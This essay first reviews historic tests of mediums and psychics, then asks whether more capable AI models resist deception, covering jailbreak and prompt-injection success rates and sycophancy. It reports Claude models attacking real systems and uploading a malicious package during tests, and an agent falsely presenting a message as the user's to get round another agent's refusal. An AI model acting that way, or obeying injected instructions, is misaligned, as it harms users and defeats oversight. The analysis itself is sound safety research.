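In 1871 William Crookes, the chemist who discovered thallium, tested Daniel Dunglas Home, a medium known for making an accordion play while holding it under a table by the end without keys. In *Researches into Phenomena of Modern Spiritualism* (reprinted 1922), Crookes describes a drum-shaped cage of wood, string and 50 yards of copper wire. The cage fitted so closely under his dining table that nobody could get a hand in over the top or a foot in underneath. He also bought a new accordion that Home had never seen. UMBC's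 *D. D. Home Accordion Test* says the accordion reportedly kept playing after Home moved both hands to the top of the table.

Nobody has established how Home did this. Sceptics have suggested a tiny mouth organ for the music and a hook or thread to move the accordion. The cage could keep Home's free hand away from the keys, but it couldn't show where the sound came from, and the guests had a poor view of it under the table. In a passage reproduced on survivalafterdeath.info, Crookes also says that seeing such things about half a dozen times had persuaded him before he arranged the tests at his house, which he did to put the matter beyond doubt.

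In 1875 the chemist William Crookes gave Anna Eva Fay, an American stage medium, an electrical test. She sat behind a curtain holding two metal handles while a weak current ran through her body to a galvanometer, which measures current. If she let go, the needle would drop. It stayed up while a bell rang and books came out through the curtain. The magician Harry Houdini later wrote that Fay told him she had put one handle behind her knee, which kept the current flowing and freed a hand. The galvanometer accurately showed that current was passing through Fay, but it could not show whether her hands were on the handles.

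Crookes also vouched for Florence Cook, whose "spirit", Katie King, walked about the room while Cook supposedly lay in a trance behind a curtain. He said he had seen the two together, but an accomplice could have played one of them. In 1880 a sitter at another of Cook's seances grabbed a spirit and found he was holding Cook in her underclothes.

### Zöllner's knots

Henry Slade specialised in slate-writing, in which messages said to be from the dead appear on a slate held by the medium, usually under a table. In London in 1876, the zoologist Ray Lankester snatched a slate from him before the spirits were supposed to have started writing, and found a message already on it. A court convicted Slade, but he won his appeal on a technicality and left for the Continent.

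The following year he met Johann Zöllner, an astrophysicist in Leipzig who believed that space had a fourth dimension. Nobody can tie a knot in a cord after its ends have been joined, because the strands would have to pass through each other. With a fourth dimension, one strand could go around the other, much as a person can step over a line that would trap a creature living on a flat sheet of paper. Zöllner sealed the ends of a cord together and held the seal on the table while the rest hung in front of him, and four knots appeared in the cord. Zöllner proclaimed this experimental evidence of the fourth dimension (Blacklock, 2018).

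The obvious explanation is that Slade switched the cord for one he had knotted and sealed beforehand. Zöllner also prepared a test in which switching wouldn't have helped. He supplied two solid rings of different woods and asked for them to be linked, which would have left permanent evidence that anyone could examine. Instead, the rings turned up around the leg of a small table. Conjurers often substitute another trick when they can't do the one requested, but Zöllner found this result even more impressive.

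### Palladino's hands

Charles Richet, a physiologist who later won a Nobel Prize, and Oliver Lodge, a pioneer of radio, tested the Italian medium Eusapia Palladino in 1894 on a small Mediterranean island that Richet used. The isolation ruled out most accomplices. In the dark, one man held or touched each of her hands while others controlled her feet, but they still felt touches and saw furniture move. Lodge left certain that some of these effects were genuine.

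Richard Hodgson, an investigator for the Society for Psychical Research, had not attended the island seances, but he objected that the reports didn't say who was holding what at each moment. He suggested that Palladino could twitch and shift until her hands were close together, then free one hand while the other passed for both. When she came to Cambridge in 1895, Hodgson deliberately held her loosely and found her doing this. Lodge accepted that she had cheated in Cambridge but maintained that the island seances had been different. Richet also continued to believe in her. Her defenders said she cheated only when investigators let her, so catching her cheating could not prove them wrong.

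### Faraday's lever

*Faraday to the Editor of the Times 28 June 1853* describes a much more successful investigation. Groups of people all over Britain had been resting their hands on tables and finding that the tables turned. They attributed this to electricity, magnetism, the rotation of the earth or the devil. Michael Faraday suspected that they were pushing the tables without knowing it.

He first checked that the table still turned when a person's hands rested on a bundle of glass, clay, tinfoil and other materials, so that nobody could object to his apparatus. He then laid a sliding card on the table and attached it to the short arm of a lever that pivoted on the table. The long arm was a pointer. It would move left if the table moved left before the hands did, but swing right if the hands pushed the card left first.

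When people couldn't see Faraday's pointer, it wavered, and their hands turned out to be pushing the way they wanted the table to go. When they could see it, both the pointer and the table stayed still, however long they waited. Faraday complained that an education system that left the public so ready to believe in mysterious forces must lack "some very important principle".

Faraday's experiment compared two explanations that made opposite predictions, and the result didn't depend on anyone's powers of observation. But he also had an easier task than Crookes. He described his table-turners as honourable and candid, and they stopped once they saw what they were doing, whereas Fay had good reason to look for a way around Crookes's instrument.

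### Witnesses to Davey's seances

Believers in slate-writing had one good argument left, which was that intelligent witnesses had written detailed accounts of events no trick could explain. In 1886 Hodgson and S. J. Davey set out to learn how accurate such accounts were.

Davey had believed in the slate-writing of the medium William Eglinton until a friend saw Eglinton faking the sound of writing. Davey then taught himself the tricks and gave a series of seances, and he and Hodgson published a report on them in 1887. The sitters included businessmen, engineers, lawyers, teachers and a professional conjurer. Davey usually denied that spirits were responsible but wouldn't say what was, and most of the sitters wrote their accounts before learning that he had used conjuring.

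The sitters reported that writing had appeared inside locked slates, and that quotations had appeared from books they had apparently picked at random. According to Davey, none of the detailed accounts was accurate throughout, and hardly any got all the important points right.

Some sitters left out crucial events. Mr Legge did not mention that he and Davey had taken a slate out from under the table and found it blank, or that Davey had then put it back alone, which was when he did the trick. Legge also wrote that he had chosen and placed a slate himself, when Davey had done both. Other sitters got events in the wrong order. Miss Y. remembered Davey standing by the table while she chose a book. He had done so for an earlier choice, but he went to the bookcase with her for the choice that mattered for the trick.

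A Mr Padshah had hoped the spirits would write his first name, Boorzu, which nobody else in the room knew. Davey scrawled "Books" on a slate to introduce his next trick, and Padshah read it as "Boorzu". He was also sure he had never lost sight of a locked slate. When Hodgson told him that he had, he recalled the moment, but two months later he had forgotten it again and suggested a different moment.

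Hodgson had seen something similar in India. An army officer told other dinner guests that he had put his own coin on the ground in front of a juggler, and that it had jumped about like the juggler's coins. In fact, the juggler had quietly taken the coin from the officer's fingers and put it down himself. The officer's wife remembered this, but he wouldn't believe her. His account ruled out the only possible explanation, so thinking harder about what he remembered would have made him more certain.

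The study has weaknesses. Hodgson and Davey decided what had really happened, and for much of it they had only their own notes and memories. They also didn't count errors in a way that would show whether some kinds of people made fewer.

### Wallace's objection

The study did not convince Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin. After Davey's death, Hodgson published explanations of many of the tricks. In *The Late Mr. S. J. Davey's Experiments*, a letter of 1893, Wallace agreed that Davey was a clever conjurer but thought he probably also had some mediumistic power. He listed nine ways in which Davey's seances differed from those he had attended with professional mediums. For example, Davey often left the room, which Wallace said those mediums had never done.

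Hodgson (1893), in *Reply to Mr. Alfred Russel Wallace*, answered that Wallace was relying on his own memory, when the experiment had shown that people misremember exactly these details. A medium might well have left the room without Wallace recalling it. Wallace had even admitted that sitters' inaccurate accounts of one of Davey's seances had led him to think a bearded figure was genuine. The figure had appeared in a dark room that the sitters said was locked and sealed, but the trick involved an accomplice who had come in through the door.

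Wallace and Hodgson also disagreed about how often Davey got people to choose the book he wanted. Wallace counted six successes among ten sitters and suspected thought-reading. Hodgson counted six successes in 14 attempts, because some sitters had picked a wrong book first. He added that conjurers routinely steer such choices, for example by warning someone off one book while waving a hand towards another.

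Hodgson's colleague Eleanor Sidgwick had proposed a better test. Someone could mix accounts of Davey's seances with accounts of Eglinton's, remove the names and ask believers to pick out the genuine ones. According to Hodgson, nobody took up the challenge. Wallace complained, fairly, that Davey had refused to perform for people with long experience of mediums. Hodgson thought such people would be easier to fool, but he had not tested this.

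### Wiseman's fake seances

Richard Wiseman, a psychologist and magician, repeated this kind of experiment with a camera. In *Belief in the paranormal and suggestion in the seance room*, Wiseman, Greening and Smith describe eight fake seances at a 1996 convention for people interested in strange phenomena. An actor had groups of about 25 people try to move luminous objects in the dark by willpower, and a hidden assistant moved two of them with a stick. The actor then said that a small table was rising, although infra-red film showed that it never moved.

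Two weeks later, 31% of the 110 people who returned a questionnaire said the table had moved. Only 10% said a handbell had moved. It had also stayed still, but the actor hadn't claimed it was moving. His claim about the table therefore seems to have added about 20 percentage points. People who already believed in seance phenomena were more likely to report that the table had moved.

In a second experiment, the actor also told people that a moving object was still. Believers were more suggestible than disbelievers only when the suggestion fitted their beliefs. About a fifth of participants thought they had witnessed something paranormal. At one set of seances, 30% of believers had strange experiences such as cold shivers or a feeling of energy, compared with 8% of disbelievers (Nyman and Wiseman, 1999).

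These experiments didn't measure intelligence or scientific training, so they can't show whether a physicist would have done better. They do suggest that prior belief matters. This may help explain why Crookes and Zöllner were poor witnesses, since Crookes was already convinced and Zöllner was trying to prove a theory.

### Uri Geller at Stanford Research Institute

Uri Geller, an Israeli performer, became famous in the 1970s for bending spoons and keys, supposedly with his mind. Krissy Wilson and Christopher French later showed people a video of a fake psychic bending a key by sleight of hand. Viewers who heard him say the key was still bending after he put it down were more likely than the others to report that it was.

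Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff, two laser physicists at Stanford Research Institute, tested Geller in 1972 and 1973 and published their results in Nature in 1974. In the best-known test, Geller sat in a shielded room and tried to reproduce drawings that the experimenters had made or selected elsewhere. He declined to respond to a few of the targets, but independent judges correctly matched all his responses to the rest. He did no better than chance with another set of drawings in sealed envelopes. Targ and Puthoff said they had not managed to study his metal-bending under adequate controls.

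In an editorial alongside the paper, Nature said that its referees had found the design weak and the safeguards vaguely described. Other critics pointed out that the shielded room had a hole in the wall for cables, and that a close friend of Geller's who might have signalled to him was often around. Targ and Puthoff denied that Geller could have got the answers in these ways. The critics never showed that he did, but an experimenter who claims a new human sense has to rule out such possibilities.

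In 1973 Geller appeared on Johnny Carson's television show. Carson had been a magician, and his staff asked the magician James Randi how to keep Geller away from the props before the show. Geller achieved almost nothing in more than 20 minutes on air, and said he didn't feel strong.

### Project Alpha

In 1979 Washington University in St Louis opened a laboratory for psychical research with a gift of $500,000. Its director, the physicist Peter Phillips, wanted to study people who claimed they could bend metal with their minds. The magician James Randi sent him a list of precautions and offered to help without pay. He advised the laboratory to mark each object permanently, put out only one at a time and never let a subject change the procedure. He also recommended having a magician present.

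Randi had also arranged for two teenage magicians, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, to apply as psychics. The laboratory chose them from about 300 applicants and worked with them on and off for about two years. It labelled spoons with paper tags on loops of string, so the two could swap the tags to make a spoon seem to have bent since the researchers measured it. When the magicians disliked a procedure, they complained until someone relaxed it. Randi had told them to confess if anyone asked whether they were cheating, and he says nobody asked.

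In 1981 Phillips showed videotapes of the pair at a conference, where other researchers criticised the controls and Randi pointed out how the two could have done the tricks. The laboratory then adopted stricter procedures, and the pair's apparent powers almost disappeared. Randi revealed the hoax in January 1983.

Phillips and his colleague Michael Thalbourne replied that the early sessions had been exploratory and deliberately relaxed, so that any ability could emerge. They said that they had never published a claim that the powers were real, and that they had stopped getting results after tightening the controls, as a good laboratory should. Others complained that Randi had wasted researchers' time and was giving his own version of events. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi doubted that the project counted as an experiment.

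A hoax on one laboratory can't show how gullible scientists are in general. But this laboratory had received the advice it needed at the start, and following it would have saved most of two years.

### Does it matter that nature doesn't cheat?

Magicians have long argued that scientists are easy to fool because they are used to studying nature, which doesn't involve deliberate deception. Scientists learn to trust their instruments and to report what they see, and a conjurer can exploit both habits. They also get little practice at spotting tricks, and little of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein think good intuition requires. Even when someone does try to deceive them in their work, such as a colleague who invents data, they often miss the fraud.

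This fits Crookes's test of Fay very well. If it were the whole explanation, though, mediums would generally fool scientists but not magicians.

Many scientists were not deceived. Lankester caught Slade cheating the year before Zöllner met him. In 1886 the geologist Henry Carvill Lewis visited Eglinton under a false name and asked three questions. He asked where his wife was, which a spirit should have known but Eglinton couldn't. He asked for the definition of the mineral idocrase, which Eglinton could look up but a spirit could give only if it knew mineralogy. He also asked for two times two, which either could answer, but that question was in a sealed envelope. Eglinton answered only the question about idocrase, in words that matched Webster's Dictionary except that he wrote "albumina" for "alumina". Lewis also noticed that nothing happened while he watched. When he pretended to read,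 he saw a tendon in Eglinton's wrist move with every scratch of the pencil.

In 1975 Brian Pamplin and Harry Collins of the University of Bath tested six children who said they could bend spoons as Geller did. The observer in the room relaxed his attention from time to time, and others watching through a one-way mirror saw five of the six cheat.

Magicians were sometimes fooled too. Samuel Bellachini, conjurer to the Prussian court, swore in 1877 that Slade's effects were not conjuring. Harry Kellar, an American magician, wrote in 1882 that he couldn't explain what he had seen Eglinton do, though he later offered money to anyone who could produce an effect he couldn't imitate. In 1908 the Society for Psychical Research sent three experienced investigators, two of them skilled amateur conjurers, to test Palladino in Naples, and they came back believing in her. Two years later, magicians and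 academics in New York hid two men dressed in black under the chairs, and the men saw her lift the table with her foot.

Edmund Gurney, another member of the Society, thought that expertise in conjuring could even mislead a person, because a conjurer who has ruled out the method he expected may decide too quickly that no natural method exists. Hodgson thought that people learned to spot a trick mainly by studying similar ones, and he had seen people miss a trick even after someone had explained it to them.

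Lewis and the Bath researchers succeeded largely because of how they designed their tests. Sidgwick had noticed that Eglinton failed whenever a test didn't require anyone to keep watching him, and Slade failed the same kind of test with the wooden rings. Scientists are well placed to design such tests, but the ones who were deceived mostly relied on their own eyes or on instruments that measured the wrong thing.

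Scientists might be easier to fool than other people, but famous cases can't show whether they are, because they leave out scientists who weren't impressed or who never went, like the two secretaries of the Royal Society whom Crookes invited to see the medium Home. To find out, someone would have to hold identical fake seances for scientists, magicians and members of the public, film them all, and compare what each group reported.

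## Whether more capable AI models are harder to deceive

Researchers can try the same deception on several AI models, repeat it thousands of times and count how often each model falls for it. Nobody has compared scientists, magicians and the public this way, by holding identical fake seances for each group.

Studies of people suggest that a model's capability, meaning how well it performs on tasks in general, should help it resist crude deception, as general ability helps people reject false headlines. Against a deceiver who adapts to the target, knowledge of the deceiver's methods and quick feedback should matter more. For a model, the closest equivalent to that knowledge is training against particular attacks.

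Most of the evidence concerns two kinds of attack. A jailbreak gets a model to break its own rules, for instance by helping with a crime. A prompt injection plants instructions in material the model reads, to get the model to follow them. For example, if someone asks an AI assistant to summarise their inbox, one of the emails might contain an instruction to forward their private messages to a stranger. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that work.

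Jailbreaks and prompt injection don't perfectly fit the definition of deception. A jailbreak can work like nagging, which gets results without changing what anyone believes. Prompt injection is closer to impersonation, because the model treats a stranger's words as if they came from its user.

### Size and jailbreaks

Researchers often use a model's size as a rough measure of its capability, much as fraud surveys use years of schooling as a measure of intelligence. Size here means the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts.

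In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tried 250 jailbreak prompts on each of seven downloadable models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The attacks succeeded 31% of the time against the smallest model and 20% against the largest. But among the five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the rate ranged from 17% to 62%, so something other than size mattered.

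Niloy and Rahaman conclude that model size does not predict robustness, but their study of seven models is too small to settle the question. Larger models tended to be safer, with a fairly strong correlation of −0.64, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.12). With only seven models, the correlation would have had to reach about −0.79 to be statistically significant.

The success rates are also uncertain, because another AI model judged the responses and counted even partly harmful ones as successes. It rated only 2.6% of responses as fully harmful. A simpler scoring rule had made Llama 3.1 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3, largely because the rule didn't recognise refusals containing a curly apostrophe.

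Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, proved a theorem about a different kind of robustness. It covers a simplified model that learns a task from examples in its prompt, while an adversary shifts the task away from what the model would normally meet. The theorem limits how badly the model can do:

error under attack ≤ normal error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a small remainder

Here ρ is the strength of the disturbance, m is the model's capacity, d is the number of dimensions in the task, N is the number of examples, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Greater capacity shrinks the first penalty. When that penalty dominates, a model with four times the capacity can tolerate twice the disturbance. The second penalty doesn't depend on capacity, so a bigger model doesn't help against a strong enough disturbance, although more examples do.

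They also tested 21 real models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model a few labelled examples of safe and unsafe text, some mislabelled, and recorded what share of the labels could be wrong before its accuracy fell below 70%. In the Qwen2.5 family, this share rose from 44% to 59% as size increased from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, but the 7-billion version did no better than the 3-billion one.

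A model that stays accurate when half its examples are mislabeled must be relying on what it already knew. That works well here, but it would also make a model hard to correct when it is mistaken. Models that couldn't reach 70% accuracy even with correct labels scored about zero on robustness by definition, which partly explains why robustness correlated so closely with ordinary accuracy (0.90).

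The two papers can both be right. Competence helps a model recognise a wrong label, but resisting a jailbreak also depends on whether the developer trained the model to refuse. Without that training, a more capable model is better at carrying out harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues also compared different sizes within the same family, while Niloy and Rahaman compared models from five developers, who presumably trained them to refuse in different ways.

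### What an attack costs

An attack that works may still take too much computing to be worth using. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computing an attacker needs to reach a 50% success rate. With the most compute-intensive of their three attacks, attacking the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 took 20 times as much computing as attacking the 0.5-billion version. With the least compute-intensive attack, it took only 2.8 times as much, and attackers who made ten attempts still succeeded 94% of the time.

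Even the 20-fold increase in compute overstates how much size protects a model. The compute-intensive attack runs the target model many times, and each run takes about 15 times as much compute when the model is 15 times bigger. By this rough calculation, the attacker needed only about a third more steps. Size still gave some protection, since this attack's success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73% with the larger model.

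The same researchers tested Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, at four stages of its training. Its size stayed the same. The table shows success rates after ten attempts.

| Stage of training | Most expensive attack | Middle attack | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training as an assistant | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After training on example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After training on people's preferences | 52% | 75% | 67% |
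| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The example answers made the model much harder to jailbreak. The last two stages, which are meant to make a model more useful, undid much of that protection.

Safety training can also have uneven results. The team compared the ordinary version of Qwen3 with one that had extra safety training. The middle attack succeeded less often against the safety-trained version (75% instead of 98%), but the expensive attack succeeded more often (67% instead of 36%). The safety training had used prompts in natural language, which the expensive attack doesn't resemble. Human expertise is often narrow in the same way, as with the auditors who are better at checking invoices than at spotting fraud.

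### Prompt injection in successive models

Developers publish reports called system cards with their new models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 showed how often prompt injection attacks succeeded for different kinds of task and numbers of attempts, while OpenAI and Google published less detail about their models at that time. Much of the evidence therefore comes from one company testing its own products.

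The next table uses results from Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5. It lists the models roughly from least to most capable. The models could reason at length before acting, and Anthropic had turned off its additional safeguards. The first column of results comes from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, and the other two give the success rate per attempt.

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Coding | Web browsing |
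|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.0% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.5% | 29.7% |

Opus 5 was much harder to attack than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was the hardest to attack in coding and browsing, even though Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 describes it as less capable than Opus and Mythos models. In web browsing, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about 30 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5.

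The pattern among OpenAI's models was different. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three GPT-5.6 models, gave way within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, compared with 30.4% and 43.9% for the other two. But Sol was hardly better than the previous generation's GPT-5.5, which gave way 20.8% of the time.

Earlier Claude models had also improved unevenly. In browser tests that Anthropic published after releasing Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against both Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did slightly better, at 12.0%, and Opus 4.5 did best, at 8.0%.

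Newer models are usually more capable than older ones, and their developers have usually trained them more heavily against known attacks. A fall in attack success rates from one generation to the next therefore can't show which change caused it. Sonnet 5's results suggest that training can matter more than capability, since the same company released it within weeks of Mythos 5.

The tests may also favour newer models. Gray Swan's automated attacker for coding tasks practised on earlier Claude models, then attacked the latest ones without practising on them. The earlier models may have done badly partly because the attacker had learned their weaknesses. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give models of different capability the same defensive training, then let an attacker practise equally on each.

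Results also depend heavily on the attacker. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 compared Gray Swan's usual coding attacker with a stronger one that had trained for longer on more varied attacks. The stronger attacker raised the success rate from 2.7% to 90.9% against Opus 5 and from 0.3% to 19.5% against Sonnet 5.

Anthropic calls this a stress test rather than a realistic threat. The attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on and made 200 attempts at each. A safety filter also redirected some requests from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8. But the stronger attacker defeated Opus 5 directly too, so the success rate below 3% had been a poor guide to how the model would cope with a better opponent.

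The redirection affects Fable 5.1's own result even more. The stronger attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts, and every success came through answers from Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the requests that the filter let through may have been easier. But the result shows that an AI product can be easier to attack than its best model.

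### Thinking longer and adding safeguards

Letting a model reason before it acts, which is a little like asking a person to reflect, doesn't reliably protect it against prompt injection. Reasoning lowered attacks' success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17% to 7% in coding but raised it from 18% to 32% in web browsing. With the stronger attacker, reasoning lowered the rate against Sonnet 5 from 40% to 19% but raised it against Opus 5 from 85% to 91%. Nobody has established why. Perhaps some injected instructions give a model more to reason about, just as a good false argument can persuade a careful reader.

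Safeguards outside the model were more dependable. Anthropic's strongest set checks both incoming text and the actions the model is about to take. In the July browser tests, it cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, and no attack on Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 succeeded. Similarly, in Lain's trial, warnings on suspicious emails protected employees more than training did.

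Simple reminders may help models as well. When Niloy and Rahaman added a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests, attack success rates fell from 50% to 10% on one model and from 45% to 5% on another. They tested only 20 prompts per model, used the flawed scoring rule, and didn't check whether the reminder also made the models refuse harmless requests.

The injection tests have a similar gap. They use only malicious instructions, so they can't show whether a model has become better at telling malicious instructions from legitimate ones or just ignores more of what it reads. An assistant sometimes has to follow instructions in a document, for example when its user asks it to fill in a form according to an attached guide.

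### Myths, trick questions and doubt

Other experiments test whether a model accepts something false, which is closer to deception in the ordinary sense. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models about the truth of 50 popular myths, such as the idea that handwriting reveals personality. They then asked again, adding a short passage that argued for each myth.

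| Model | Myths accepted without a passage | Myths accepted after a supporting passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 51% |
| Llama 4 | 8% | 4% |

Without the passages, all four models did better than people, who accepted 51% and 63% of the myths in the results Koopman and Zuccon used for comparison. But every statement on the list was supposed to be false, so a model that always answered "false" would have got full marks. The list may also have been in the models' training data, because it comes from a well-known 2009 book.

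Gemini and Llama 4 started with the same score, but after reading the passages, Gemini accepted about half the myths and Llama 4 almost none. A model that first answered correctly evidently didn't always stick to its answer. The human participants didn't read any passages, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they would have resisted the myths better.

Capability seems to help more with trick questions. In a 2023 study, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues gave language models reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers, including variants of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Among early models, larger ones made more of the intuitive mistakes that people make, but the later models behind ChatGPT mostly avoided them. McGuire's theory of persuasion predicts this kind of rise and fall, because a model has to understand a question before a tempting answer can mislead it.

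The same may be true of jailbreaks in disguised language. A weak model can be safe because it doesn't understand the request, so greater capability could make it more vulnerable until it also learns to recognise what the request is for.

Models can also abandon correct answers under social pressure. In 2023 Philippe Laban and colleagues had ten models answer questions and then challenged their answers, for example by asking if they were sure. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average and became less accurate overall. Such a challenge contains no argument to evaluate, so better reasoning doesn't obviously help.

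More capable models still have this weakness. In July, Anthropic reported how recent Claude models responded when users pressed them on claims the models could recognize as wrong. Opus 5 gave in more often than Sonnet 5, but less often than most others. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authority it couldn't verify more readily than Opus 5 did. This is worrying because many frauds against people start with someone claiming to be from a bank or the government.

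### Shops and markets

In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Employees talked the model into giving discounts, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were staff. The model agreed and said it would stop, but within days it was offering discounts again.

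Later Claude models did better in a second phase and made the shop mostly profitable. But they also had better tools and stricter procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer, and Anthropic thought the procedures helped a great deal. The trial therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from greater capability.

Some weaknesses remained. The AI shopkeepers favored signing a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that American law bans onion futures. Anthropic suspected that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which inclined them to please customers. Pleasing customers in this way is closer to giving in to a guilt trip than to being tricked.

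Journalists at the Wall Street Journal tried harder to cheat a similar shop in their own newsroom, and persuaded the AI shopkeeper to give away its stock. Andon Labs then added a second AI as the shopkeeper's boss. A reporter responded with forged company documents, which both AIs accepted, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Theranos's investors had made much the same mistake when they trusted the supposed Pfizer report.

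Each of these trials involved one shop and customers who enjoyed testing it, so they resemble case histories more than experiments. Microsoft researchers compared several models more systematically in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which AI agents bought from businesses run by other AI agents. Some businesses used manipulation, from fake credentials to prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of it. GPT-4o resisted the fake credentials but sent all its payments to the manipulative sellers when they used prompt injection. Two small models were vulnerable to both.

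This fits the prediction about crude deception fairly well, because only the weakest models fell for false signs of status. But the sellers used fixed tactics, so the experiment can't show how Sonnet 4 would have done against a seller who kept adapting to it.

### Claude models that thought they were in a simulation

Capable models can also believe a false description of their own situation. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

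The testers believed what they had told the models, so this was not deception under the traditional definition, but the models' mistake is still relevant. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they were doing.

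This looks rather like Levine's truth-default theory, except that there were grounds for suspicion and the models explained them away. They had some reason to, because developers constantly test models in simulations. A model that always assumed it was in a test would usually be right during testing. Motivated reasoning is another possible explanation, because accepting the evidence would have meant abandoning the task.

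Four incidents are too few to tell whether greater capability makes this mistake more or less likely. But it does make the mistake more dangerous, because a weaker model with the same false belief might not have been able to break into anything. Testing before release may also miss the problem. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators caught these cases and its own internal evaluations did not.

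### How models differ from people as targets

Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so an injected instruction that works on one copy of an AI assistant will probably work on most other copies doing the same job. An attacker could send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing anything about their owners. By contrast, if a phishing email fools 5% of employees, the other 95% may notice it and warn their colleagues.

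This also weakens the defence of asking several AI models to check each other. Five copies of one model would tend to miss the same fraud, like the five investors who copied each other's checks. Different models are more independent, but some attacks work on more than one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues developed an attack on a small Qwen model and tried it on a larger Qwen model from the next generation, it succeeded 15% of the time.

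Attackers can also keep trying. A failed scam puts a person on guard, but a model usually starts each conversation with no memory of earlier attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100.

If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

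1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The actual figure was much lower, so some targets must have been far harder to break than others. Persistence helps attackers a great deal, but they don't always succeed.

AI models can exploit this lack of memory in each other. In one case that Anthropic found through internal monitoring, Fable 5.1 asked a second AI agent to post a review. The second agent refused because the request hadn't come from the user. Fable 5.1 then tried to start a fresh agent with a message falsely presented as the user's, but a separate safeguard blocked the command.

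A developer can train a model on thousands of attacks, check whether the training worked and install the improved version everywhere. Employers have less control over training, because employees can close a training page without reading it, as many did in San Diego. Kahneman and Klein consider feedback essential for expertise, and developers can provide it on a scale that no human profession can match, though only for attacks they know about.

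A language model also receives its instructions and the information it reads as one sequence of text. A person who finds an order addressed to them in a stranger's report can see that it didn't come from their boss. Developers train models to treat a user's request differently from text in a report, but no physical barrier separates the two.

Some researchers have already tried to exploit this in peer review. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers from 14 institutions that contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to give favourable reviews. A human reviewer who noticed such an instruction would probably reject the paper, but an AI reviewer might obey it. Nikkei's count doesn't show how often the instructions worked.

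Finally, attackers become more capable too, whereas in most human fraud the swindlers' intelligence presumably changes little from one decade to the next. AI models already write convincing phishing emails and out-argue expert debaters, and Gray Swan's attacker is an AI system. A test that keeps the same attacks as models improve will therefore overstate how much harder the models have become to deceive.

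### Reasons for optimism and pessimism

One reason for optimism is that injection success rates have fallen quickly. In the July browser tests, the rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5, and to zero with the additional safeguards. On a newer and larger version of Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time, with some requests redirected to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another generation in November, so developers have frequent chances to fix what attackers find.

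AI models could also do the tedious checks that people skip, like those that might have exposed Theranos and Frank, and do them every time. The risk of looking ignorant or losing an invitation to invest needn't deter an AI assistant, provided its developer hasn't trained it to be too agreeable.

Pessimists can answer that defences often look strong until someone seriously tries to defeat them. Opus 5 resisted 97% of attempts, but only 9% after Gray Swan improved its attacker. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks designed around 12 published defences beat them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

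As models become more capable, people also trust them with more. Suppose the success rate of attacks falls from 5% to 0.5%, but AI agents read 20 times as many malicious messages because more people use them. The number of successful attacks would double. Each one could also do more damage if the agents control bank accounts rather than just summarise emails.

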